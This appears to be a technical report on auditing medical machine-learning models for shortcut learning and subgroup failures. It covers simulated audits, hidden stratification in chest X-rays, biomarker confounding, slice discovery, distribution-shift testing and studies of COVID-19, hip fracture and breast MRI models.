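Roy and colleagues built *KAISEN* to find out when each part of an audit stops working. They simulated patients for 16 prediction tasks, with 15 attributes such as income, insurance and age, and planted disparities whose causes they knew. Because all the data are synthetic, the sizes of the disparities are not evidence about real patients, but the simulations show how an audit can go wrong.

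For each attribute they measured the largest gap between any two groups in either sensitivity or the false-alarm rate. A larger gap did not reliably mean stronger evidence:

| Attribute | Average gap | Ill patients in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.51 | 39 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
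| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The test could not reliably have detected an age gap three times as large as the average one, so an auditor could not conclude from the last column alone that the model treats all ages alike. This problem was worse for combinations of attributes. Race and insurance together produced the largest average gap, 0.70, but split the patients into 14 groups, the smallest of which had about three ill patients. Roy and colleagues did not test these combinations for significance or claim the gaps as findings.

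One recommendation is to print the smallest detectable gap beside every result. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the figure is only a rough guide. By the formula used to calculate it, 12 of the 15 attributes had gaps too small to detect reliably, yet seven of those 12 had significant gaps in all 16 tasks.

A more serious failure occurred when the researchers used the audit to explain the gaps. In this step, the auditor names the columns that might stand in for a patient's group, replaces their values with ones typical of another group, and measures how much the predictions change. The auditor also takes a second measurement to look for signs of bad labels. When the researchers supplied the correct columns and planted at most one cause at a time, the procedure gave the right explanation in all 144 cases. When they supplied unrelated columns, it failed in all 48 cases with a planted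 model fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the gaps to the labels in the other 12, with nothing in the output to indicate a mistake.

This is a particular problem for unanticipated correlations, because an auditor who hasn't thought of the right column will supply the wrong one. The procedure also reported only one cause when the researchers had planted two. In 48 cases where both the model and the labels were at fault, it identified only the model 21 times and only the labels 27 times.

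### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

Chest X-ray collections seldom have a column for chest drains, so the most important comparison for a model that detects collapsed lungs, between X-rays with and without drains, may be impossible until someone adds one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, did this for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets of cases within one label that can affect a model's performance and its consequences for patients.

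A radiologist reviewed an existing model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labeled the test images for drains and found one in 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains treat collapsed lungs, which can kill if untreated but are usually harmless once treated, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

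The model's alarms were also correct more often for patients with a drain than for those without, at 0.90 compared with 0.60. This figure is less informative than it looks because it depends on how common illness is in each group. In the two-cue example, the model flags every patient with the trace, and 90% of those alarms are correct because 90% of those patients are ill.

The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, or 0.91. They must therefore have used somewhat different labels or negatives for the overall figure. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap of 0.17.

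The radiologist found the drains because he recognised them and they were common among the misses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that this kind of review depends on the reviewer recognising a pattern and can easily miss rare groups. The alternative is to list the clinically important subclasses beforehand and label the test set for all of them. This is more systematic, but it takes a lot of expert time and covers only the subclasses that the people making the list thought of.

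### Tumour biomarkers and tumour grade

A recorded attribute can explain a model's good score even when the model uses real features of diseased tissue. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined models that predict a tumour's molecular properties, such as a mutation, from an image of stained tissue. Developers hope such models could be a quick, cheap alternative to molecular tests. The study covered more than 8,000 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial (womb lining) cancer.

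Many molecular properties of tumours occur together, and many also correlate with grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope. A model can therefore predict a mutation by recognising a high-grade tumour. To test for this, the researchers measured the AUC separately among tumours of the same grade or with the same status on a related biomarker.

Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* includes the researchers' replies to reviewers, which give results for mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer. The researchers trained two models on features from TITAN, a foundation model for pathology, one to predict only TP53 mutations and the other to predict several biomarkers at once. They cross-validated both models on the collection used for development and also tested them on an external collection.

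| Model | Collection | AUC, all tumours | AUC, high-grade tumours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biomarker | development | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Several biomarkers | development | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| One biomarker | external | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers | external | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The link between grade and the mutation differed in the external collection, which could explain why the models did worse there. Another TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the development collection but 0.36 on those in the external one, which is worse than guessing. Three kinds of model showed similar drops, so the choice of network does not seem to be the cause.

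The replies also address whether patients' demographics could explain the drops. Among White patients, the AUC for the oestrogen receptor, a biomarker that guides breast cancer treatment, was 0.85 for tumours of any grade and 0.66 for grade 1 tumours, so race can't account for that drop. When the researchers trained a separate model for each grade, the AUC for TP53 in breast cancer fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. This result is harder to interpret because each of those models also had fewer patients to learn from.

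Confusing two biomarkers can lead to the wrong treatment. In bowel cancer, mutations of the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, a sign that the tumour cannot repair its DNA properly. The instability predicts a good response to immunotherapy, while doctors treat the most common BRAF mutation with drugs that target it. A model that recognises the combination will score well overall but can mislead doctors about a patient who has only one of the two.

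A serious objection to comparing tumours of the same grade is that it can remove some genuine evidence of a mutation. Grade is based on how the tissue looks, so a mutation that makes cells look more abnormal will also raise the grade. Holding grade fixed would then lower the AUC even for a model that had learned exactly how the mutation alters tissue. The drops in AUC alone therefore don't show that the models learned something improper.

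For a hospital, though, it matters more whether the model adds anything to what pathologists already report. The University of Warwick's press release on the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, gives accuracy scores of just over 80% for the models on some tasks and around 75% for tumour grade alone. Comparing a model with a simple baseline like this is useful because nobody has to decide which features are legitimate. Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models cannot replace molecular tests, although they may help decide which patients to test first.

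### Other reasons for a gap

A model may perform worse in one subgroup because those cases are harder to diagnose, rather than because it uses a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1% overall, but 90.0% for subtle fractures. A faint fracture line is hard for anyone to see, which is enough to explain the gap. The 90.0% estimate is also imprecise. It is based on only 38 fractures, of which the model missed about four, and its confidence interval is roughly 76% to 96%.

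Incorrect labels also produce performance gaps between subgroups. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled as normal or abnormal, another model had an overall AUC of 0.91, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A radiologist who checked the original labels found that only 60% of the degenerative cases had been labeled abnormal. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct, and some of its real mistakes may have come from learning the faulty labels. A model can also perform well on a rare subgroup. This model's AUC was 0.98 for X-rays showing metal hardware, such as screws and plates, even though hardware was much less common than joint disease.

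Gaps between demographic groups are especially hard to interpret because several of these causes can be present together. In a 2025 study, researchers at Harvard Medical School found such gaps in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks they gave to pathology models. Unequal numbers of patients explained some of the gaps, but others appeared when the groups were of similar size. The researchers thought that differences in how common a cancer is, and in the mutations behind it, also contributed. The study introduced FAIR-Path, a method that trains a model to emphasise differences between cancers and play down differences between demographic groups. FAIR-Path reduced the gaps by about 88%, but this does not identify their cause, and whether a network encodes a patient's race is a separate question.

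The direction of the errors helps to separate these explanations. A model that relies on chest drains should miss collapsed lungs without drains and also raise false alarms on healthy lungs with drains. Subtle or badly labeled disease gives no reason to expect those false alarms, so an auditor who finds a gap should check for them too. Comparing cases of similar difficulty, such as collapsed lungs of the same size, also helps, as does having experts check the labels in the group with the worst results. If a large gap remains after these checks, a shortcut becomes much more likely, and the auditor can test for it directly by changing the cue in the image.

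### Searching for unrecorded subgroups

Slice discovery automates the search that the radiologist did by eye. In this report, a slice is a set of similar cases on which the model fails, found by an algorithm without using a recorded attribute. Most methods follow the same sequence of steps.

The auditor first turns each test case into an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the embeddings from the model they were auditing. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead used a separate network trained on images paired with text. Such a network places the phrase "chest drain" near images that show one.

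An algorithm then groups the cases into clusters. Clustering by appearance alone may produce groups that have nothing to do with the model's errors, so *Domino* also uses each case's label and the model's prediction. For each case and each possible slice, it multiplies

P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × [P(label | slice) × P(prediction | slice)]^γ

and adds the results over all slices. It adjusts the slices to make these sums as large as possible across the dataset. The number γ sets the balance. At zero, the algorithm groups cases only by appearance. As γ increases, it favours groups that share a type of error, such as ill patients whom the model called healthy, even if they look less alike.

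Next, the auditor ranks the clusters by error rate and sets aside those with too few cases. They then have to work out what the cases in a high-error cluster have in common. *Domino* describes a cluster by comparing phrases with it in a shared embedding space for images and text. A newer approach uses a language model that can read images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which deals with non-medical images, subtracts the average embedding of each class so that the clusters depend less on the main object and more on its surroundings. It then combines several images from each cluster into a collage, which the language model describes in five words.

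The last step is to test the description, which is still only a hypothesis, on cases not used in the search. For example, if the description is "collapsed lung without a drain", clinicians can label new X-rays for drains without seeing the model's output. The auditor then compares the model's sensitivity for collapsed lungs with and without drains, as for any recorded attribute. The earlier sample-size calculation still applies, so if 20% of collapsed lungs have no drain, the auditor needs about 1,255 X-rays of collapsed lungs to get 251 without one.

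Even a very simple search can find subgroups on which a model performs poorly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a standard clustering method to the X-rays showing a collapsed lung and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. A drain was visible in only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the subclasses. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error cluster, even though the model performed very differently on images showing the disease.

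### How well slice discovery works

Real datasets rarely come with a list of the slices on which a model fails, so researchers usually plant some and check whether the search finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this in 1,235 settings, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a rare subclass, a subclass with unreliable labels, or a label correlated with something irrelevant. *Domino* found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings.

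In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended *Domino* to use radiology reports and recorded details of the scan along with the X-ray. They planted three faults in chest X-ray models. In the first, tubes and other devices were more common in training images without a collapsed lung. In the second, side views of enlarged hearts were rare, and in the third, 30% of the abnormal frontal views were mislabelled. They repeated each experiment 100 times and counted how many of the slice's ten best-fitting cases had the planted attribute.

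| Information used | Misleading devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| X-ray and scan details | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Scan details only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| Report and scan details | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| No search (all misclassified cases) | 47% | 30% | 67% |

For misleading devices, the fault most like a shortcut, searching the X-rays raised the share of retrieved cases that were relevant from 47% to 57%. The high scores for the side view are less impressive than they seem because the scan details include the view, so it was not really unrecorded. With wrong labels, the X-ray search did no better than taking all the misclassified cases. More than half of the runs that used only scan details found no valid slice. In every experiment, Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five slices, which they could identify because they knew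 the answer, whereas a real auditor would have to examine every slice.

Their descriptions were more useful than these scores suggest. The method picks out words that appear more often in the reports or scan details of misclassified cases than in those of correctly classified cases with the same label. For the misleading devices, it found "tube" and "line". For the wrongly labeled frontal views, it found "portable", which is indirectly correct because portable machines take frontal views. But hospitals also use portable machines for the sickest patients, so an auditor who did not know the answer could easily have blamed the severity of their illness.

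Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, looked for slices in real data without planting any. They fitted a version of *Domino* to one set of images and applied its 15 groups to another, which guards against groups that exist only by chance. For a model that detects enlarged hearts on X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases, produced no group with accuracy that low. The low-accuracy groups did not match any of those attributes well, so it remains unclear what their members had in common.

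Their most striking result comes from skin images. In one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, the model was right only 5% of the time. This could be an important failure, or it could result from how the group was formed. The clustering used the model's predictions, and an accuracy of 5% means that the model called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant, so the group may consist mainly of lesions that the model flagged. Malignant lesions are rare in this collection, so most flagged lesions will be benign whatever the model relies on. Testing the group on new images would not show which explanation is right, because the algorithm would again use the predictions to decide which images belong to it. The auditor would have to define the group by what its images show.

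### Where the search fails

A search cannot group cases by a cue that the embedding does not represent. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore details of how an image was taken, and many shortcuts depend on those details. Some embeddings do retain them. Those of pathology foundation models, for example, strongly reflect the medical centre. But an auditor can't assume that a particular embedding contains a cue just because the clinical model uses it. One simple check is to add a visible mark to some test images and see whether they move together in the embedding. Another is to repeat the search with a different embedding, although Bissoto and colleagues got similar results from a network trained on everyday images and one trained on medical images.

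Clusters can also be noise. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of patient, and an algorithm divides 600 cases at random into 15 groups of 40. There is a 47% chance that the model's accuracy is 80% or lower in at least one group. Someone who looks at the images in that group will probably find something they share, especially if a language model has already suggested five words to describe them. On new cases that share that feature, the model's accuracy would be about 90%.

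Researchers disagree about what makes a good slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours slices whose members all share one failure, even if this splits a larger failure across several slices. Small, uniform slices are easier to describe, but each contains fewer cases, so a later test is less likely to confirm the failure. An auditor who finds several similar slices should consider whether they have a common cause before testing them one by one.

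Slice discovery also relies on model errors, so it could not have found the pneumonia model's asthma rule, which gave accurate predictions on the internal test set. When a shortcut does cause errors, they may be rare. An auditor can look for more of them in external data, where the link between the cue and the disease may be weaker.

### From failing cases to the cue

A slice shows which cases the model fails on, but not which part of the image caused the errors. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) try to find that part, and they allow for a model using different shortcuts in different images. Their method compares saliency maps from three networks. The first is the model under audit. The second predicts a recorded attribute that might act as a shortcut, such as the patient's sex. The third predicts the disease but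 was trained on data in which that attribute was roughly balanced, so it is less likely to use the shortcut.

The researchers divide each map into a grid and rank the squares by importance. They then remove from the other two rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain, and correlate what remains. A high correlation suggests that the audited model relies on regions that are informative about the attribute and whose importance the disease alone does not explain. The researchers then cluster the images by the regions responsible for this correlation and for the audited model's agreement with the balanced model.

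Achara and colleagues tested their method on five collections, including chest X-rays, skin images and pathology slides. Within the same dataset, they found several distinct patterns with different error rates, which an average map of the whole dataset would have hidden. Some groups contained a large share of the model's errors, so reviewers could start with those. The regions are less certain than the groups, because two maps can also agree about a square when both give it less importance than expected. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that their method is for characterising shortcuts linked to known attributes. It needs a label for the attribute and a balanced training set, neither of which is available for a cue nobody has thought to record.

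## Testing the model under distribution shift

A distribution-shift test can expose a shortcut even when nobody has identified or recorded the cue behind it. The auditor runs the finished model on cases where some correlations differ from those in the development data, then compares its performance with the internal test results. If the model relies on a cue that no longer predicts the label, it will perform worse on the new cases. The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on which correlations changed, which in turn depends on where the new cases come from.

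### Choosing the new cases

Cases from a later period at the same hospital are usually the easiest to get. They can expose reliance on anything that has changed since, such as a scanner the hospital has replaced. But most of the staff's habits stay the same, so shortcuts based on them still work. When Ramadan and colleagues split their Boston admissions by date, for example, the billing codes still revealed the outcome.

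Developers with data from several hospitals can leave one out of training, test on it, and repeat this for each hospital. The test hospital then differs from the training hospitals in equipment, patients and some local habits, although hospitals in one network may share software and protocols. Few public datasets allow this test. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes eICU, a collection of American intensive-care records, as a rare exception. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings*, note that clinical models have done significantly worse in hospitals or regions absent from their training data.

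Testing at an external hospital in another network or country changes more things at once, often including how people assign the labels. This makes the test harder to pass and its results harder to interpret.

The auditor can instead select or weight the test cases so that a suspected cue no longer predicts the label. This test can use the original hospital's data, so the scanners and the labelling stay the same and a drop in performance is easier to explain. But it only works for cues that somebody has suspected and recorded.

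Matching also discards cases. In the two-cue example, a balanced test set could contain the 100 ill patients without the trace, the 100 healthy patients with it, and 100 patients from each of the two common groups, which is only 400 of the 2,000 patients. Reweighting keeps all 2,000, but each patient from a rare group counts five times and each patient from a common group counts 0.56 times. Because the result depends heavily on the 200 patients in the rare groups, it is only about as precise as one from 720 equally weighted patients.

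### The two-cue model at a new hospital

Suppose the two-cue model is used at a new hospital that gives the treatment to half of its patients, whether or not they have the disease. Half of the patients have the disease, as before, and the medical sign is just as reliable.

| Cues the model uses | Accuracy, old hospital | Accuracy, new hospital | AUC, old hospital | AUC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
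| sign only | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| trace only | 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| both | 90% | 50% | 0.954 | 0.65 |

The model that uses both cues still flags everyone with the trace, so it is right half of the time. Its AUC is better than chance because it also uses the sign. In half of the pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, both or neither have the trace, and the sign ranks them with an AUC of 0.80. In the other pairs, only one patient has the trace, and that patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, so the AUC for these pairs is 0.50. The model's overall AUC is the average of the two, 0.65.

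The failure can also be invisible in the AUC. At a hospital where nobody has received the treatment yet, the model would flag no one, but its AUC would still be 0.80, the same as among the old hospital's patients without the trace.

### Dividing a drop in performance

A model can do worse at a new hospital for two broad reasons. Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Under concept shift, that relation changes, so the same input corresponds to a different risk.

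Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop between the two. Let P be the old hospital and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates at each for patients with input x. The relation can be compared only for kinds of patients that both hospitals treat, so the method uses a shared mix, S, which gives most weight to inputs common at both. Writing E_S for an average over that mix, and E_P and E_Q for averages over the hospitals' own patients,

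increase in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The middle term measures the effect of the changed relation, because it compares the hospitals on the same mix of patients. The outer terms measure the effect of the changed mix. One covers familiar patients who were already hard to classify and have become more common, and the other covers patients who were rare or absent in the old data. In practice, the auditor trains a classifier to tell the hospitals' patients apart and gives the most weight to patients whose hospital the classifier cannot confidently predict.

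In the two-cue example, the error rises by 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%. With the shared mix that Cai and colleagues recommend, the three terms are about 3, 29 and 8 points. The first and third terms, 11 points together, come from the changed mix of patients. The model does worse at both hospitals on patients whose sign and trace disagree, and these patients rise from 26% to 50% of the total. The second term comes from the changed relation between the cues and the disease. For example, a patient with the trace but not the sign had a 69% risk of disease at the old hospital and has a 20% risk at the new one.

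The result depends on which columns the auditor supplies. If nobody has recorded the trace and the auditor describes patients by the sign alone, the two hospitals seem to have identical patients, and all 40 points fall into the middle term. A large middle term may therefore indicate an unrecorded cue, but it could also reflect a real change in the disease or the labels.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to a model that predicts hospital readmission. The model was trained on the general patient population, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from the changed mix of patients. The method also estimates how much each variable, such as a particular diagnosis, contributes to the change in performance. This is more useful than a list of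 the variables that differ most between the groups, since the model may hardly use some of them. If a few diagnoses explain much of a drop, the hospital still has to find out why their rates differ. Retraining can help if the patients have different illnesses, but if staff record the same illnesses differently, changing the documentation may be better.

Reweighting the old data to resemble the new patients corrects only for a change in the mix of patients. *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift* (2021) showed this with two test sets that had identical inputs, one of which had an altered relation between input and label. Reweighting did not fix the drop in performance on the altered set.

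A correctly identified change in the patient mix may explain only part of a drop in a model's performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) moved a model that predicts death in intensive care from four hospitals in the American Midwest to four in the South. Earlier work had found only limited drops in this setting, so the researchers changed the share of older patients in the training data to create a larger one. Their method correctly identified the change in age, but training on data that corrected for it reduced the drop by only 36.6%.

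### When the labels change

People at different hospitals can also use the same diagnostic word differently. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues' *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) compared models across several chest X-ray collections and concluded that the problem with generalization was a shift in the labels, not the images. The study's slides, *On the limits of cross-domain* (2020), include an early test of a model trained on the NIH's X-rays and applied to PadChest, a Spanish collection.

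| Finding | Change in AUC | AUC, NIH | AUC, PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Consolidation | +0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Mass | +0.01 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Nodule | −0.07 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Infiltration | −0.13 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

An auditor who looked at only one finding might have suspected a shortcut (from infiltration) or thought the model unusually robust (from pneumonia). The mixed results suggest checking the labels first. Having the same radiologists relabel a sample from both hospitals would show how much of each change comes from the labels.

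### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington began their investigation with an external test. They trained networks on two datasets, using the same approach as the developers of published COVID-19 detectors.

| Dataset | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays collected as COVID-19 cases |
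|---|---|---|
| I | 112,120 from one American hospital | 408 from scientific publications and websites |
| II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

Dataset I resembled the data used for the published detectors. The researchers expected fewer misleading differences between the two sources in Dataset II because both were in the same region. However, its X-rays came from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

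Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on their internal test set but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset, losing about half or more of their advantage over chance. Drawing both groups from one region had not solved the problem.

The researchers then tested other explanations for the drop. To check whether large networks are especially prone to shortcuts, they tried a smaller network and a logistic regression, but neither generalised better. Training a network on COVID-19 alone, instead of on COVID-19 and 14 other findings, did not help either.

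A more serious possibility was that the label meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays in publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in a patient whose lungs look normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop persisted, which makes this explanation much less likely, though some other difference between the patients could still explain it.

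The researchers first made saliency maps to find the shortcuts. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. These markers differed in style between the sources.

Next, they trained one network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and another to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which pushed the generators to copy every visible difference between the groups. To discourage unnecessary changes, they penalized the generators when an image altered in one direction and then back did not match the original. The generators changed the density of the lungs, as a real sign of COVID-19 would, but they also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the images. The original classifiers usually assigned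 the generated images to the opposite class, so they must have relied on something the generators changed. But because the lungs and markers changed together, this did not show which of them the classifiers had relied on.

Swapping only the markers was more informative. In one pair of X-rays, giving the COVID-negative image the positive image's marker raised the model's estimated probability of disease from about one in a million to about 50%. Giving the positive image the negative image's marker lowered its probability only slightly, to about 99%, but both changes were large on the log-odds scale. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

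The researchers also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where shoulders tended to appear in images from COVID-19 patients. This raised the model's score significantly more than moving random patches did, but the estimated probability of COVID-19 was still below 1%. These experiments are good evidence that the model responded to the markers and the patient's position, but an example like this cannot show how often such cues decide the diagnosis.

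Some shortcuts also worked on the external data. The difference in patients' positions was present in both datasets, so it could have helped the networks in both. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at hospitals they had not trained on. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19, since about half had disappeared and these shortcuts could explain part of the rest.

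That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers did not measure the share directly. The direction of the X-ray is also a doubtful example in these data. In Dataset I, 26% of the images from the COVID-19 source were taken from front to back, compared with 40% of the others. In Dataset II, the shares were 58% and 5%, so a network that learned this link from one dataset would have been misled by it in the other. Position is a better example, because the researchers had shown that the model responded to it.

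In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study contribute X-rays from patients both with and without the disease. This would prevent a model from predicting the label perfectly from the institution alone, although disease rates could still differ between institutions.

### Hip fractures and matched patients

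In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used matching to find out what a fracture model had learned. Their dataset contained 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and about 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. It also included five facts about each patient, including age, pain and any recent fall, and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

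Networks predicted all 19 of these variables from the X-ray better than chance and identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. The fracture network had an AUC of 0.78. The hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

The researchers then kept the 207 X-rays with fractures in the test set and selected about as many without fractures from increasingly similar patients.

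| Basis for selecting X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| random | 0.77 |
| same age and sex | 0.76 |
| all patient variables | 0.67 |
| patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With the fullest matching, the network did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching can make a test harder for any model, because healthy hips in frail patients who have just fallen may look more like broken ones, but a model that could detect fracture lines should still have beaten chance. The two-cue model has learned something medical, so it keeps an AUC of 0.65 when the trace becomes uninformative. This network had only 572 X-rays with a fracture to learn from, and had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures.

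A fracture model by Gale and colleagues passed a similar test, with an AUC of 0.99 both before and after matching, so matching does not make the task impossible. However, fewer variables were available for matching Gale's patients, so the test could have missed a shortcut based on an unrecorded variable.

### Breast scans from one hospital

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) created distribution shifts within a single hospital's data. They used MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients to train and test networks that detect whether an image slice contains a tumour. For each experiment, they chose the slices so that one property matched the label. For example, all the slices with a tumour came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all those without came from 3-tesla scanners. The validation set, which they used to choose the best version of each network,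 had the same correlation, but the test set came from randomly selected patients.

| Property linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (smallest comparison dataset) | 71% | 77% |
| type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| menopause | 85% | 71% |
| ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% |
| image upright or upside down | 100% | 52% |

These figures are for ResNet-50, a standard network, and a network of a different design gave a similar pattern. Ten repetitions with different patients confirmed the results for field strength and orientation. People can easily see that an image is upside down, but the researchers could not distinguish the two field strengths by eye. A developer choosing by validation score would have preferred the two models that were nearly useless on the test set.

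Both shortcuts matched the label perfectly in training, which is an extreme case. The experiment shows which properties a network can easily exploit, but the weaker correlations in real hospital data would probably do less damage. The results for menopause and ethnicity are also harder to interpret because training set size differed between experiments.

### Estimating the drop without external data

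Many developers have no data from another hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate external performance from the original data alone. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each image, the time points of each heart tracing, or the words and letters of each note. This destroys the shapes and meanings a doctor would use but preserves overall properties such as the proportion of dark pixels. They then train a new model on the scrambled data. If it beats chance, they treat the excess as a measure of shortcuts and subtract it from the original model's score:

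estimated external AUC = internal AUC − AUC on scrambled data + 0.5.

They tested the method on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients. These are some of the results:

| Development data | Internal AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
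| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

(The published estimates sometimes differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding.)

On average, the internal AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The models trained on scrambled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on scrambled external data, which supports the idea that they had learned cues specific to their own hospitals. But some individual errors were large. The estimate was 0.18 too low for heart tracings, and for the CheXpert X-rays it was further from the truth than the uncorrected internal score.

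The method wrongly assumes that overall brightness and signal strength are never medical evidence. Fluid makes parts of a lung look whiter, and a thickened heart muscle can produce larger electrical signals, which may help explain the error for heart tracings. Scrambling also destroys the shape of a chest drain or a laterality marker, so the method can miss shortcuts that depend on shape. The scrambled model is separate from the original, so its score measures how useful the remaining cues could be, not how much the original model relies on them. A low scrambled score therefore does not show that a model is safe, though a high one is a good reason to look for external data.

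### Failures hidden by a good external average

A model that relies on a shortcut can also keep its score at a new hospital. The two-cue model would do so at a hospital that starts treatment equally early, but it would be wrong for every patient there whose trace does not match their disease. A model that used the sign alone would be right for 80% of those patients.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such patients without knowing the cue. Earlier research had found that models with better internal accuracy usually have better external accuracy too, and some researchers took this to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare. OODSelect searches the external data for cases where models with better internal accuracy tend to do worse.

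For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections to predict whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. They recorded which models classified each external image correctly. An algorithm then chose a fixed number of images so as to minimise

correlation(internal accuracy, accuracy on the chosen images)

across the models. They chose the images using some of the models and checked the correlation on others.

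Over all 71,433 external images, the correlation was 0.86. In a chosen subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60. Most of the images can show the opposite trend from the whole if the trend in the rest is strong enough. For example, if a better internal score goes with a loss of 1 percentage point in accuracy on 77% of the images and a gain of 10 points on the rest, average accuracy still rises by about 1.5 points.

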